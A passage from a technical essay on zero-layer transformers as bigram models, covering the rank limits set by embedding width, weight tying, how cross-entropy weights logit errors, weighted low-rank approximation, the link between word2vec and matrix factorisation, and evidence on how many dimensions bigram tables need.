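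Yang and colleagues included a control in which the bound could not matter, because the vocabulary was far smaller than the width of 1,024. They trained a recurrent network to predict single characters in text containing only letters and spaces. The ordinary softmax and the best mixtures all scored 1.49 bits per character on the test text, as one would expect if the mixtures' advantage on large vocabularies came from the rank of the table.

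With an output bias b_y = log P(y), the dot products only have to represent the PMI, so none of the d coordinates are needed for unigram frequencies. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) similarly interprets the bias in a tied model as the logarithm of a reference distribution over tokens. With a free bias, the smallest width for an exact fit is the rank of A after subtracting the average of each row and then of each column. This is at most one less than the width needed without a bias.

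Adding a bias changes only the right-hand side of the constraints. For the same coefficients, Σ_y a_y log Q(y|x) now equals Σ_y a_y b_y, which need not be zero but is still the same for every current token. On the line, a bias of −5 on the middle token allows a nearly equal split between left and right, with a probability of 0.498 for each. But the middle token then has a probability of at most 0.0034 after every current token, so the model can no longer fit a row in which that token is common.

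A zero-layer transformer with layer normalisation is still a bigram model, but normalisation restricts the vectors it can use to represent tokens. Before the learned gain and offset are applied, a normalised vector's coordinates sum to zero and its length is √d (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). When the width d is 2, the only such vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the model gives every current token one of just two next-token distributions.

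At realistic widths the restriction is minor, because a model of width d + 2 with layer normalisation can reproduce any model of width d without it. One extra coordinate compensates for the requirement that the coordinates sum to zero. The other lets each embedding be extended to the required length in a direction orthogonal to every unembedding. If any of the original embeddings are already too long, they can all be scaled down and the unembeddings scaled up by the same factor.

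### Weight tying

Weight tying, which sets u_y = e_y, restricts the predictions of a zero-layer transformer even at full width. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to two 2017 papers on recurrent networks, one by Press and Wolf and the other by Inan and colleagues. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. The Qwen3 family, for example, ties the matrices in models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in models with 8 billion or more.

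A zero-layer transformer that generates text is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. With tied weights L[x,y] = L[y,x]. Let π(x) be Z_x divided by the sum of Z over all tokens. Then

π(x) Q(y|x) = exp(L[x,y]) / Σ_z Z_z = π(y) Q(x|y)

Summing over x shows that π is the long-run share of each token in the generated text. The equation therefore makes the pairs "x y" and "y x" equally common in that text. A chain with this property is called reversible, and a tied zero-layer transformer can express only reversible chains. If it were trained on a text that repeats "one two three", it would generate "three two one" as often as "one two three".

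Not every reversible chain is possible either. The squared distance between two embeddings cannot be negative, so

L[x,x] + L[y,y] − 2 L[x,y] = |e_x − e_y|² ≥ 0

Exponentiating and dividing by Z_x Z_y gives

Q(x|x) Q(y|y) ≥ Q(y|x) Q(x|y)

If two tokens often follow each other, at least one of them must also often follow itself. For two different tokens x and y, Q(x|x) is at most 1 − Q(y|x), and Q(y|y) is at most 1 − Q(x|y). Substituting these into the inequality gives Q(y|x) + Q(x|y) ≤ 1.

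The twelve-bigram text breaks this rule. It is reversible, since every pair occurs as often as its reverse, but "the" and "cat" each follow the other with probability 0.75. The best tied model has a loss of 1.299 on this text at any width, compared with a floor of 0.606 and a loss of 1.330 for the unigram table. It gives "the" and "cat" the same embedding, of length √(log 3), and gives "a" and "dog" the zero vector. After "the", it assigns probability 0.375 to "cat" and the same to a second "the". Its loss exceeds the floor by exactly log 2 because it always gives articles and nouns equal total probability of coming next.

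An output bias doesn't change either result, because it adds the same b_x + b_y to both sides of each comparison, but layer normalisation can invalidate both. It divides the logits for each current token by a different number, which breaks the symmetry. A negative gain on a coordinate also makes it possible for two tokens to each have a higher logit for the other than for a repeat of itself.

Models with separate matrices learn different vectors for the two roles. Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the embeddings to the unembeddings of an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model. Even after that mapping, the average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was only 0.574, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

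## Which low-rank table does the training loss prefer?

A width below V rules out most logit tables, but infinitely many tables of rank d remain. If none of them fits the corpus exactly, they differ in where their errors fall, and training minimizes the amount these errors add to the cross-entropy. An error of a given size can add a lot or almost nothing, depending on how common the token pair is.

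### The cost of an error in the logits

Take a row in which every probability is positive, and let δ[x,y] be the model's error on a pair, so that L[x,y] = log P(y|x) + δ[x,y]. The exponential of this logit is P(y|x) exp(δ[x,y]). Summing over the row gives E[exp(δ)], the average of exp(δ) under P(·|x). Therefore

Q(y|x) = P(y|x) exp(δ[x,y]) / E[exp(δ)]

and log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)] = log E[exp(δ)] − δ[x,y]. Averaging this over the next tokens gives the KL divergence of the row, so the row adds to the loss

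P(x) · (log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ])

The formula is exact for errors of any size. Adding a constant c to every δ in a row does not change the loss, because it adds c to both terms and the two c's cancel.

For small errors, log E[exp(δ)] is approximately E[δ] + ½ Var(δ), which leaves

cost ≈ ½ P(x) Var(δ)

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same approximation for small changes to the logits of any softmax model. The exact KL divergence is ∫ (1 − t) Var_t(δ) dt, where t runs from 0 to 1 and Var_t(δ) is the variance of δ under the model's distribution when the errors are tδ. This follows from integrating the second derivative of log E[exp(tδ)], which is Var_t(δ), twice. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) uses the same function but states the result for the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. If the largest and smallest errors in a row differ by s, the variance is at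 most s²/4, so the KL divergence is at most s²/8. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove this bound to compare the predictions of one model run on different software, and report no violations in 7,000 comparisons.

Now suppose only one logit in the row is wrong, by δ, and the pair has probability p = P(y|x). The cost becomes

P(x) · [log(1 − p + p exp(δ)) − pδ]

For a common pair with P(x) = 0.05 and p = 0.5, an error of one nat adds 0.0060 to the loss. The same error adds only 7.2 × 10⁻¹³ for a rare pair with both probabilities equal to one in a million. The first increase is about 8.4 billion times the second.

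The effect of a large error on a rare pair depends heavily on its direction. If p is one in a million, a logit that is 10 nats too low adds 0.000009 to the KL divergence of its row. A logit that is 10 nats too high adds 0.022, about 2,400 times as much, because the model gives the pair a probability of about 2%. A narrow model can therefore underestimate rare pairs with little effect on the loss, but it cannot overestimate many of them by a large amount without raising the loss substantially.

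Absent pairs are the extreme case. Their log-probability is minus infinity, so δ is undefined. If m is the total probability that the model gives to absent successors of x, the cost of the row is

P(x) · (log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ] − log(1 − m))

where the averages run over observed successors only. The particular logits of the absent pairs matter only through m. Once they are low enough, they can take any values at almost no cost.

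### What singular value decomposition minimises

By contrast, truncated SVD, which keeps only the d largest parts of a table, minimises the unweighted sum of squared errors, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936. The minimum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. An error of one nat adds 1 to the sum of squared errors whether it falls on the common pair above or the rare one.

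A corpus of 152,420 bigrams over four tokens shows how much this can matter. The tokens c1 and c2 are common, r1 and r2 are rare, and the counts are invented:

| Current token | c1 next | c2 next | r1 next | r2 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 300 | 300 |
| c2 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 300 | 300 |
| r1 | 300 | 300 | 9 | 1 |
| r2 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 9 |

Row shifts and an output bias can account for most of the logarithms of these counts, leaving one pattern in each block. The entries differ from what the shifts and bias predict by ±log 2 in the common block and ±log 3 in the rare block. The singular values of these patterns are 2 log 2 = 1.386 and 2 log 3 = 2.197, respectively.

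A model with an output bias and a width of one can represent only one pattern. Truncated SVD keeps the rare pattern because it has the larger singular value. By the formula for excess loss, the model's loss is then 0.190 nats above the floor. Keeping the common pattern instead brings the loss within 0.00006 nats of the floor, even though the sum of squared errors is two and a half times as large.

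A small squared error guarantees a small loss. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) proves that a row's KL divergence is at most a quarter of the sum of its squared logit errors. The converse fails because errors on rare tokens can add arbitrarily little to the loss.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found a similarly loose relation in practice. They trained output matrices of limited rank on top of Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters. They compared the losses with the smallest relative error that a matrix of the same rank could achieve in approximating the model's original output matrix. The loss grew slowly with this error, and performance started to decline only once the error exceeded 0.6. They also use the Eckart–Young theorem to bound the loss, but see no particular reason why the closest matrix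 should have the lowest loss.

### Probabilities and weighted squares

Besides SVD of the log-probabilities, there are three other obvious ways to choose a low-rank table:

| Method | How much a small error of δ nats counts | Exact solution from an SVD | Local minima that are not global |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of log-probabilities | δ² | Yes | No |
| SVD of probabilities | About P(y\|x)² δ² | Yes | No |
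| Weighted squares on log-probabilities | δ² times a chosen weight | Only for special weights | Possible |
| Softmax fit (cross-entropy) | About ½ P(x,y) δ², after the best row shift | No | Possible |

An SVD of the probabilities P(y|x) gives likely successors more weight, and in the four-token corpus it keeps the common pattern. But it doesn't weight rows by P(x). A token that occurs only once has a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has the largest sum of squares possible for a row of probabilities. A very common token with many different successors has a row with a much smaller sum of squares. SVD therefore gives a lot of weight to rows that hardly affect the loss. Its approximations can also contain negative "probabilities", which non-negative factorisations of the counts avoid.

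Weighted squares come closer to the loss. The variance of δ equals the smallest value of Σ_y P(y|x) (δ[x,y] − c)² over all constants c, so for small errors the total excess loss is about

½ Σ_x Σ_y P(x,y) (δ[x,y] − c_x)²

with the best constant c_x for each row. The weight on each pair is its share of all bigrams in the corpus. Finding the best table of rank d under such a criterion is weighted low-rank approximation.

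*Weighted Low-Rank Approximations* (Srebro and Jaakkola, 2003) explains why the weights make this much harder. Without weights, every point where the slope is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss can still decrease in some direction. With weights, there is no general formula for the solution, and local minima can appear. Their example is a rank-one approximation of a table with rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1). With equal weights there is a single minimum, but a second, worse one emerges as the weights on the diagonal grow. With SVD, the best table of rank d + 1 always contains the best table of rank d, but with weights it need not.

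An ordinary SVD does solve the weighted problem if the weights form a rank-one table, meaning that each weight is a row factor times a column factor. One multiplies every entry by the square root of its weight, takes the SVD, and undoes the scaling. The weights P(x,y) have rank one only if successive tokens are independent, in which case there is nothing to learn about pairs. Using P(x)P(y) instead gives a solvable approximation that works well if the dependence is weak. In the four-token corpus, this scaling changes the singular values of the common and rare patterns to 0.688 and 0.009, so the SVD now correctly keeps the common pattern.

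Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, prove that no efficient algorithm can solve every weighted problem, even at rank one, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. This worst-case result concerns squared error and does not imply that tables from real text are hard to fit. Srebro and Jaakkola found that gradient methods usually reached the global minimum. When they added noise to a rank-three table, with variance that differed by up to a factor of 100 between entries, the weighted fit typically recovered the table with less than a twentieth of the error of a plain SVD, which ignores the weights.

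Absent pairs expose a more basic problem, because their weight P(x,y) is zero. Gillis and Glineur give a small example in which one of four entries has no weight:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | no weight |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

As ε approaches zero, the rank-one table with rows (1, 1/ε) and (ε, 1) matches the three weighted entries as closely as desired, but the unweighted entry grows without limit. If the entries were logits, the model would put nearly all of its probability on a pair that never occurs. *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (Landgraf and Bellay, 2017) notes that GloVe, a word-embedding method from 2014, gives absent pairs zero weight when it fits log counts. GloVe only has to produce useful vectors, but a language model also has to keep the probability of absent pairs low.

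### The softmax fit

Minimising the cross-entropy itself is the method that accounts for both frequent and absent pairs. Statisticians studied this kind of problem long before transformers, as a generalisation of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the low-dimensional subspace with the smallest squared distance to the data, which is equivalent to assuming that the data are points in the subspace plus Gaussian noise. *A Generalization of Principal Component Analysis to the Exponential Family* (Collins, Dasgupta and Schapire, 2001) replaces the Gaussian with other distributions, such as the Bernoulli for binary data or the Poisson for counts. The parameters of the distribution, rather than the data, then have to lie in the low-dimensional subspace.

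The multinomial distribution, whose parameters are logits, is appropriate for a choice among many options. *Explaining and Generalizing Skip-Gram through Exponential Family Principal Component Analysis* (Cotterell, Poliak and colleagues, 2017) shows that a word-embedding model with a full softmax is exponential-family PCA with a multinomial distribution, applied to a table of co-occurrence counts. If the table holds bigram counts, the paper's objective is the training loss of a zero-layer transformer with the sign reversed. The objective uses the raw counts, so it doesn't require taking the logarithm of zero counts.

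The loss is convex in W_E when W_U is fixed, and in W_U when W_E is fixed, but not in both together. Convexity means that every local minimum is global. With W_U fixed, each e_x solves a separate regression problem. Collins and colleagues suggest optimising the two matrices in turn, and prove that any table this process converges to is a stationary point, where the slope is zero. They left open whether it could be only a local minimum. They also note that the optimum may lie at infinity, as it does for a corpus with absent pairs, and add a small penalty to keep the solution finite.

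The softmax fit can get stuck even with three tokens and a width of one. Suppose a text consists of long runs of the tokens A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of it. Each token then nearly always follows itself, and we can ignore the few places where runs meet. Because the width is one, the unembeddings lie on a line. The middle token never has a probability above one half, so its loss is at least log 2 per occurrence, while the losses of the other two can be close to zero. The average loss therefore stays above 0.5 log 2 ≈ 0.347 with A in the middle, but can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 log 2 ≈ 0.139 with C in the middle.

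To leave the middle, A's unembedding has to pass B's or C's. At the point where A and C coincide, neither can have a probability above one half, so the loss is at least 0.7 log 2 = 0.485. Where A and B coincide, the loss is at least 0.555. A model with A in the middle and a loss below 0.485 therefore cannot reach the better arrangement through changes that only lower the loss. Training starts near log 3 = 1.099, above both bounds, so it may still reach the better arrangement.

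Srebro and Jaakkola fit a related model for yes-or-no data by solving a series of weighted problems, each based on a quadratic approximation of the loss around the current table. The same step for a softmax gives each pair the weight P(x)Q(y|x), which uses the model's current probability, and sets its target to

L[x,y] + [P(y|x) − Q(y|x)] / Q(y|x)

up to a row shift. For an absent pair, the target is always one nat below the current logit, and the weight shrinks as Q does. Absent pairs thus count for as long as the model gives them noticeable probability. Gradient descent changes both matrices together without solving these subproblems.

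### The parallel with word embeddings

Elhage and colleagues note that their claim about zero-layer transformers resembles an earlier claim that many word embeddings come from factorising a table of log-likelihoods. The earlier claim comes from Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), which analyses skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a training method in the word2vec software. SGNS learns one vector for each word w and another for each context word c. It uses their dot product s to distinguish real pairs, which occur near each other in the text, from pairs with a randomly drawn context word, and it draws k random pairs for every real one.

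Let A = P(w,c) be the share of the pair among all real pairs, and B = k P(w) P(c) its expected rate among the random ones. The part of the objective that concerns this pair is

A log σ(s) + B log σ(−s)

where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). If the vectors are long enough for every s to vary independently, the maximum is at exp(s) = A/B, or

s = PMI(w,c) − log k

So SGNS factorises the PMI table, shifted by a constant. Levy and Goldberg show that a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, factorises log P(w|c) − log k, which is closer to the table of a zero-layer transformer. The two methods factorise different tables because SGNS simplifies noise-contrastive estimation. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) explain in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that noise-contrastive estimation approximately maximises the log-probability of a softmax, but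 that they were free to simplify it because they only needed good vectors.

A bigram table counts only adjacent pairs, in order, whereas SGNS uses a window on both sides of each word. In SGNS, "Barack Obama" counts both as "Barack" with "Obama" in its context and as "Obama" with "Barack" in its context, so the PMI table is symmetric. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes how the original word2vec draws the window size at random between 1 and a maximum, which gives distant pairs less weight. With a maximum of 5, it always counts adjacent words but counts words five positions apart only one time in five.

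The losses differ too. SGNS classifies each pair separately as yes or no, so row shifts change its predictions and the corpus determines every entry. It also doesn't need the unigram term log P(y), which a next-token model must learn in its vectors or output bias.

Even a version of SGNS that counted only adjacent pairs in order would distribute its errors differently. Landgraf and Bellay show that SGNS is a weighted PCA for binary data, in which each pair has weight A + B and a target probability of A / (A + B). Absent pairs keep the weight B and a target of zero, so training pushes their scores down. Near the optimum, a small error of δ costs

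½ δ² · AB / (A + B)

and AB / (A + B) is smaller than both A and B. Suppose x and y each make up one token in 100,000, and y follows x half the time. With k = 5, an error on this pair costs about 5,000 times less in SGNS than in next-token prediction. Cross-entropy therefore puts far more emphasis on strong associations between uncommon words.

Levy and Goldberg also compared SGNS with truncated SVD, using 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. For the SVD, they set all negative or undefined entries of the shifted PMI table to zero. The percentages show how far each method's objective was from its optimum:

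| Random pairs per real pair (k) | SVD, width 100 | SVD, width 1,000 | SGNS, width 100 | SGNS, width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 7.40% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 39.3% | 7.13% |
| 15 | 266% | 265% | 7.80% | 5.97% |

They suggest that SVD does badly because it weights all entries equally, so the many zeros pull it towards a table of zeros. However, the table they compressed was already a bad solution, at least for k = 15. They report that it deviates from the optimum by only 0.00002% before compression, which is impossible for the objective as they define it. The average of exp(PMI) over random pairs is 1, so at most one random pair in 15 can have a PMI above log 15, and the table gives the rest a score of zero. Each zero score on a random pair adds log 2 to the loss. With 15 random pairs for each real pair, this adds up to at least 14 log 2 = 9.70 per real pair.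 Giving every pair a score of −log 15 would bring the total loss per real pair to only 3.74. Much of the gap at k = 15 therefore comes from the zeros in the table, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of equal weighting.

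## How many dimensions does a bigram table need?

How much a narrow width raises a zero-layer transformer's loss depends on the text. If a few hundred patterns account for nearly all of the dependence between adjacent tokens, a width of 768 barely raises the loss. If the dependence is spread over tens of thousands of patterns, the loss stays well above the floor H however long the model trains. Most of the evidence comes from tables and models that differ from a bigram table in important ways.

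### The high-rank hypothesis

Yang and colleagues conjectured that the log-probability table of natural language has a high rank, possibly as high as V. They could not prove this because nobody knows the true distribution of a language, but they gave three reasons to believe it.

Predictions depend on context. After "north", the word "korea" is likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American domestic history. This example applies to a table with a separate row for every long context. It has no direct bearing on a bigram table, which has a single row for "north" that averages over all its uses.

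They also argued that a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic patterns combine to produce every next-token distribution, and that linguistics offers no natural candidates for such patterns. This argument applies to bigrams too, but it is weak evidence because the components of a singular value decomposition need not correspond to anything linguists have a name for.

The last reason is experimental. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary softmax with their mixtures of softmaxes, which escape the rank bound, on Penn Treebank, a small news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000. The ordinary model's log-probability table had a rank of 400, its width. The mixtures had much higher ranks and, up to a point, lower perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy):

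| Softmaxes in the mixture | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

However, adding softmaxes also adds parameters, so the table cannot show that the rank caused the improvement.

### A weak link between rank and performance

In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) built a family of softmax variants with two settings, fixed before training, that change the rank without adding parameters. Across a grid of settings, the correlation between rank and performance was 0.48 on Penn Treebank and 0.53 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without outliers, the correlations dropped to 0.24 and 0.21. One variant raised the average rank on Penn Treebank from 402 to 8,904, but perplexity only changed from 57.08 to 57.00, which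 was not statistically significant.

The mixture of softmaxes performed better, with a perplexity of 54.91, but its rank is probably not the reason. With 15 softmaxes on WikiText-2, weaker dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting) raised the rank but made the perplexity worse. Parthiban and colleagues also tuned a mixture and an ordinary softmax model with about 17.5 million parameters each. The mixture reached a perplexity of 56.39 and the ordinary model 56.45.

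The rank counts every non-zero singular value equally, however small it is. Parthiban and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the largest parts it takes to reach a given share of the table's sum of squares. On Penn Treebank they found:

| Model | Rank | Parts for 99.9% | Parts for 99.99% | Parts for 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 52 | 201 | 306 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,983 | 81 | 1,521 | 6,428 |

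Most of the mixture's rank comes from very small parts. But the percentages make the approximations look better than they are, because log-probabilities are negative and mostly far from zero. If the entries average −12 with a standard deviation of 3, a table with −12 everywhere accounts for 94% of the sum of squares, even though it has rank one and no effect on the predictions. The 0.1% that an approximation misses would then be 1.7% of the variation around the average. It would be more informative to subtract the average from the table before counting parts.

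### Artificial bigrams of known rank

The true rank is known when the data is artificial. In *Bigram 3*, a blog post from January 2026, Liu trained zero-layer transformers with separate embedding and unembedding matrices on random bigram data. Liu multiplied a random V × R matrix by a random R × V matrix and divided by √R to get a table of logits with rank R. Applying the softmax to each row gave the transition probabilities, from which Liu sampled the training pairs. The floor H can be calculated exactly from the same probabilities.

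With V = 10 and R = 3, a width of 3 was enough to reach the loss floor and smaller widths were not, as the rank theorem predicts. With V = 100 and R = 20, Liu varied the width from 1 to 20 and found that the excess loss fell roughly as one over the width.

Liu presents this as a generalisation of an earlier scaling result whose mechanism is superposition. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has coordinates, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d. Careful arrangement helps little: for V unit vectors, the average squared dot product between different vectors is at least

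(V − d) / (d (V − 1))

which is close to 1/d when V is much larger than d. If these overlaps act as errors in the logits, and the excess loss is proportional to the squared errors, the excess loss also falls as 1/d. The argument requires no particular structure in the data.

For Liu's data, though, the law can only be approximate, because the excess loss can reach zero at a width of 20, which no power law does. The excess should also fall more slowly than 1/d at first. If the random entries are standard normal, the largest of the 20 parts accounts for only about an eighth of the table's sum of squares. By the small-error formula, going from width 1 to width 2 then removes roughly an eighth of the excess, whereas a 1/d law removes half. Between widths of 3 and 12, the excess falls to about a quarter by the same formula, in line with 1/d. In real text, unlike in this experiment, the log-probability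 table has no known finite rank and most pairs never occur.

Liu also tested the part of the table that needs only one coordinate, the overall token frequencies. In *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, another post from January 2026, Liu trained a model of width one on ten tokens drawn independently from Zipf's law, and the loss converged to the entropy. The model had tied weights, which Liu shows cannot reproduce the frequencies exactly. They can come as close as desired, however. If p_x is the frequency of token x and e_x = c + (log p_x)/c, then

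L[x,y] = c² + log p_x + log p_y + (log p_x)(log p_y)/c²

The first two terms are row shifts, and the last vanishes as c grows, which leaves log p_y.

### Next-token tables from real text

Godey and colleagues measured singular values on real text. They counted 5-grams (sequences of five tokens) in three corpora: the film reviews of IMDb, Wikitext, and The Pile, a large and varied collection. They did this with two tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 30,000 and 50,000. Each row of their table is a four-token context that occurs in the corpus, and it holds the observed probability of every next token. If σ_k is the kth singular value, the relative error of the best approximation of rank d is

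error(d) = √(Σ_{k>d} σ_k² / Σ_k σ_k²)

The error starts at 1 for d = 0. Halving it took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. An error of one half means the discarded parts hold a quarter of the sum of squares.

These numbers far exceed the width of small language models, but they describe a table of probabilities. The logits that produce those probabilities can have a much lower rank. Many four-token contexts occur only once in a corpus, and the row for such a context has a 1 for the token that followed and zeros elsewhere. Suppose every row is like this, and n_y contexts are followed by y. The columns of the table are then perpendicular to each other, and the singular values are the square roots of the n_y. It follows that

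error(d)² = the share of contexts whose next token is not among the d most common ones

so the error depends only on how unevenly the next tokens are distributed. If they follow Zipf's law, the error reaches one half at about 2,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 30,000, and at about 2,900 for one of 50,000. The first figure is already at the upper end of the measured range, although the calculation contains no information about which contexts precede which tokens. Yet a softmax model of width two can match such a table to any precision, by the construction of Godey and Artzi, because each row has a single certain successor. The measured singular values are therefore poor evidence that next-token prediction needs thousands of dimensions.

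The error measure also ignores how often each context occurs, so it has the same bias towards rare rows as an SVD of bigram probabilities.

### Output layers of restricted rank

Godey and colleagues measured how limiting the rank of the output matrix affects the loss of Llama-7B and several Pythia models. They froze all the other weights and made each output matrix a product of two trainable matrices, V by r and r by d, which limited its rank to r. They trained each version on about 150 million tokens from The Pile and searched for a suitable learning rate for each r. Performance dropped noticeably when r was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

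The experiment was part of an explanation for why Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. Over the same period, the singular values of each model's unembedding matrix became nearly equal, and then one became much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues attribute this to the models' small widths, but acknowledge that they could follow the process in only one family of models.

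The threshold of 1,000 avoids two weaknesses of the 5-gram tables, since the restricted layers produce logits and their loss gives more weight to frequent contexts. But it does not carry over directly to zero-layer transformers. The final vectors of a pretrained model must distinguish a vast number of long contexts, whereas a zero-layer transformer has only V different inputs. The frozen layers also could not adapt to the narrower output. In a zero-layer transformer, W_E and W_U train together, so the embeddings can adapt to the narrow unembedding matrix. Both differences suggest that bigrams need fewer dimensions than this experiment indicates, but not how many fewer.

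### From long contexts to single tokens

The bigram row for a token x is a weighted average of the rows for all the longer contexts c that end in x:

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) P(y|c)

Averaging the rows of a probability table cannot raise its rank, so the bigram probability table has at most the rank of the table for longer contexts.

Averaging probabilities over contexts can increase the width needed to represent their logarithms. Take the earlier width-one model, with the tokens left, middle and right on a line. It can make "left" nearly certain in one context and "right" nearly certain in another. If both contexts end in the same token x and are equally common, the bigram row for x gives "left" and "right" probabilities near one half and "middle" a probability near zero. No embedding can produce that row with these unembeddings, because the probability of "middle" must be the geometric mean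 of the other two. Other width-one unembeddings could produce it, but they could not also exactly match the row of a second token that is followed by "left" with the same near-certainty in every context. The two tokens' bigram rows therefore need a width of two, although a width of one was enough for all the longer contexts. The mixture of softmaxes also gets its high rank by averaging probabilities.

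A bigram log-probability table can thus have a higher rank than the table for longer contexts. Tokens such as "of" or a comma, whose successors depend heavily on the earlier text, are the most likely to have rows that raise the rank. A bigram table has far fewer rows than a long-context table, but each row is not necessarily simpler.

### Rank from sampling noise

Estimating a bigram table from counts in a finite text adds rank that the language does not have. Suppose a language has 1,000 equally common tokens, each independent of the one before. The current token then doesn't help predict the next, so the best table has the same logit everywhere. In a sample of 10 million bigrams, each pair occurs about 10 times on average, give or take 3. The logarithms of the counts therefore vary by about 0.3, and after centring the table almost certainly has the full rank of 999.

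Fitting all of this noise lowers the training loss by about

V² / (2n) = 0.05 nats

where n is the number of bigrams, and it raises the loss on new text by about the same amount. The noise is spread thinly over the singular values, with no part holding more than about 0.4% of its sum of squares. A model of width 50 can therefore fit at most about a fifth of it. The number of dimensions a table needs thus depends on whether the goal is a low loss on the training text or on new text.

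Noise of this kind is widespread in real bigram tables. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used GPT-2's vocabulary to count bigrams in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. They found about 130 million different bigrams, of which about 97 million occurred five times or fewer. The logarithm of a count of five has a sampling error of roughly 0.45, so most of the observed entries are imprecise.

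Research on word embeddings treats the number of dimensions as a trade-off, since too few lose part of the signal and too many admit noise. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) models the estimated table as a true table plus noise. The best number of dimensions is the one that brings the dot products between the learned word vectors closest to those from the noise-free table. For the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus of more than two billion tokens, *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) estimated this number at 391 for a PMI table and 255 for a table of log counts. For the log counts, any number from 115 to 491 gave an error within 5% of the minimum, and any from 41 to 1,269 within 20%.

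These widths are for tables of logarithms with one row per word, so they are closer to the zero-layer case than the 5-gram results are. But the tables stand in for those behind word2vec and GloVe, which count words that occur together within a window. The criterion is also based on distances between word vectors, and it gives no special weight to predicting the next word after common words.

### The closest measurements for bigrams

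Nobody appears to have published either the loss of zero-layer transformers on real text at a range of widths or the singular values of a bigram log-probability table, though two studies come close.

Foster, Rodu and Ungar (2012), in *Spectral dimensionality reduction for HMMs*, studied how to fit hidden Markov models, which generate words from a small set of unobserved states. Using word counts that Google had collected from the web, they compressed the table of joint probabilities P(x,y) for a 10,000-word vocabulary to m dimensions and recorded the smallest remaining singular value. It fell roughly as m^−3.2, so ten times as many dimensions made it about 1,600 times smaller.

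The singular values of the joint table understate the importance of rarer pairs, so this steep fall does not show that a few dozen dimensions capture nearly everything. A small squared error in a pair's log probability has weight P(x,y)² in the joint table but P(x,y) in the training loss. A pair that is 1,000 times rarer therefore counts 1,000 times less in the loss and a million times less in the joint table.

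Barkeshli and colleagues measured the loss itself, though with two-layer transformers. They removed every bigram that occurred five times or fewer, which left 33 million, and used the remaining probabilities to generate artificial text. Each token in this text depends only on the previous one. They trained models of different sizes on it and fitted the loss with

loss = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, including both embedding matrices. The average α was 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across different amounts of training data. The estimated entropy of the text was 5.40 nats. For the same kind of model trained on the original web pages, α was only about 0.5, so additional parameters reduce the excess loss much faster for bigrams than for ordinary text.

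With a vocabulary of 50,257, most of a narrow model's parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. At a width of 256, these matrices hold 25.7 million parameters if they are separate, while two standard layers hold about 1.6 million. The parameter count N is then nearly proportional to the width d, so the excess loss falls roughly as 1/d, the same rate Liu found.

The layers give these models no advantage over a zero-layer transformer with the same width and separate matrices. When the next token depends only on the current one, the best prediction after x is the same in every context. A zero-layer transformer can therefore store as e_x whichever of the two-layer model's final vectors for x gives the lowest expected loss. The best zero-layer loss at each width is thus no higher than the two-layer loss. Zero-layer transformers could still improve at a different rate as width increases,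 because the two-layer results also depend on how well training worked.

The rate may have little to do with language. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer models on random walks over a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. Each step goes to a random neighbour, so the walks are also bigram text, but their token frequencies do not follow Zipf's law. The average α was 1.03, compared with 0.67 on a smaller graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 connections. These exponents do not translate directly into widths, because the layers hold a larger share of the parameters when the vocabulary is small. Still, the similar values for web bigrams and the larger graph fit an explanation like superposition, in which the excess loss falls gradually with width for many kinds of table. If so, there would be no specific number of dimensions below V that a bigram table needs, and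 each doubling of the width would remove about half of the remaining excess.

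## Which token pairs does a narrow model get wrong?

A narrow model can predict the most likely successor of every token almost perfectly, and usually several of the next most likely ones. More of its excess loss comes from unusual combinations of successors and weak preferences between fairly common words.

### Tokens on a circle

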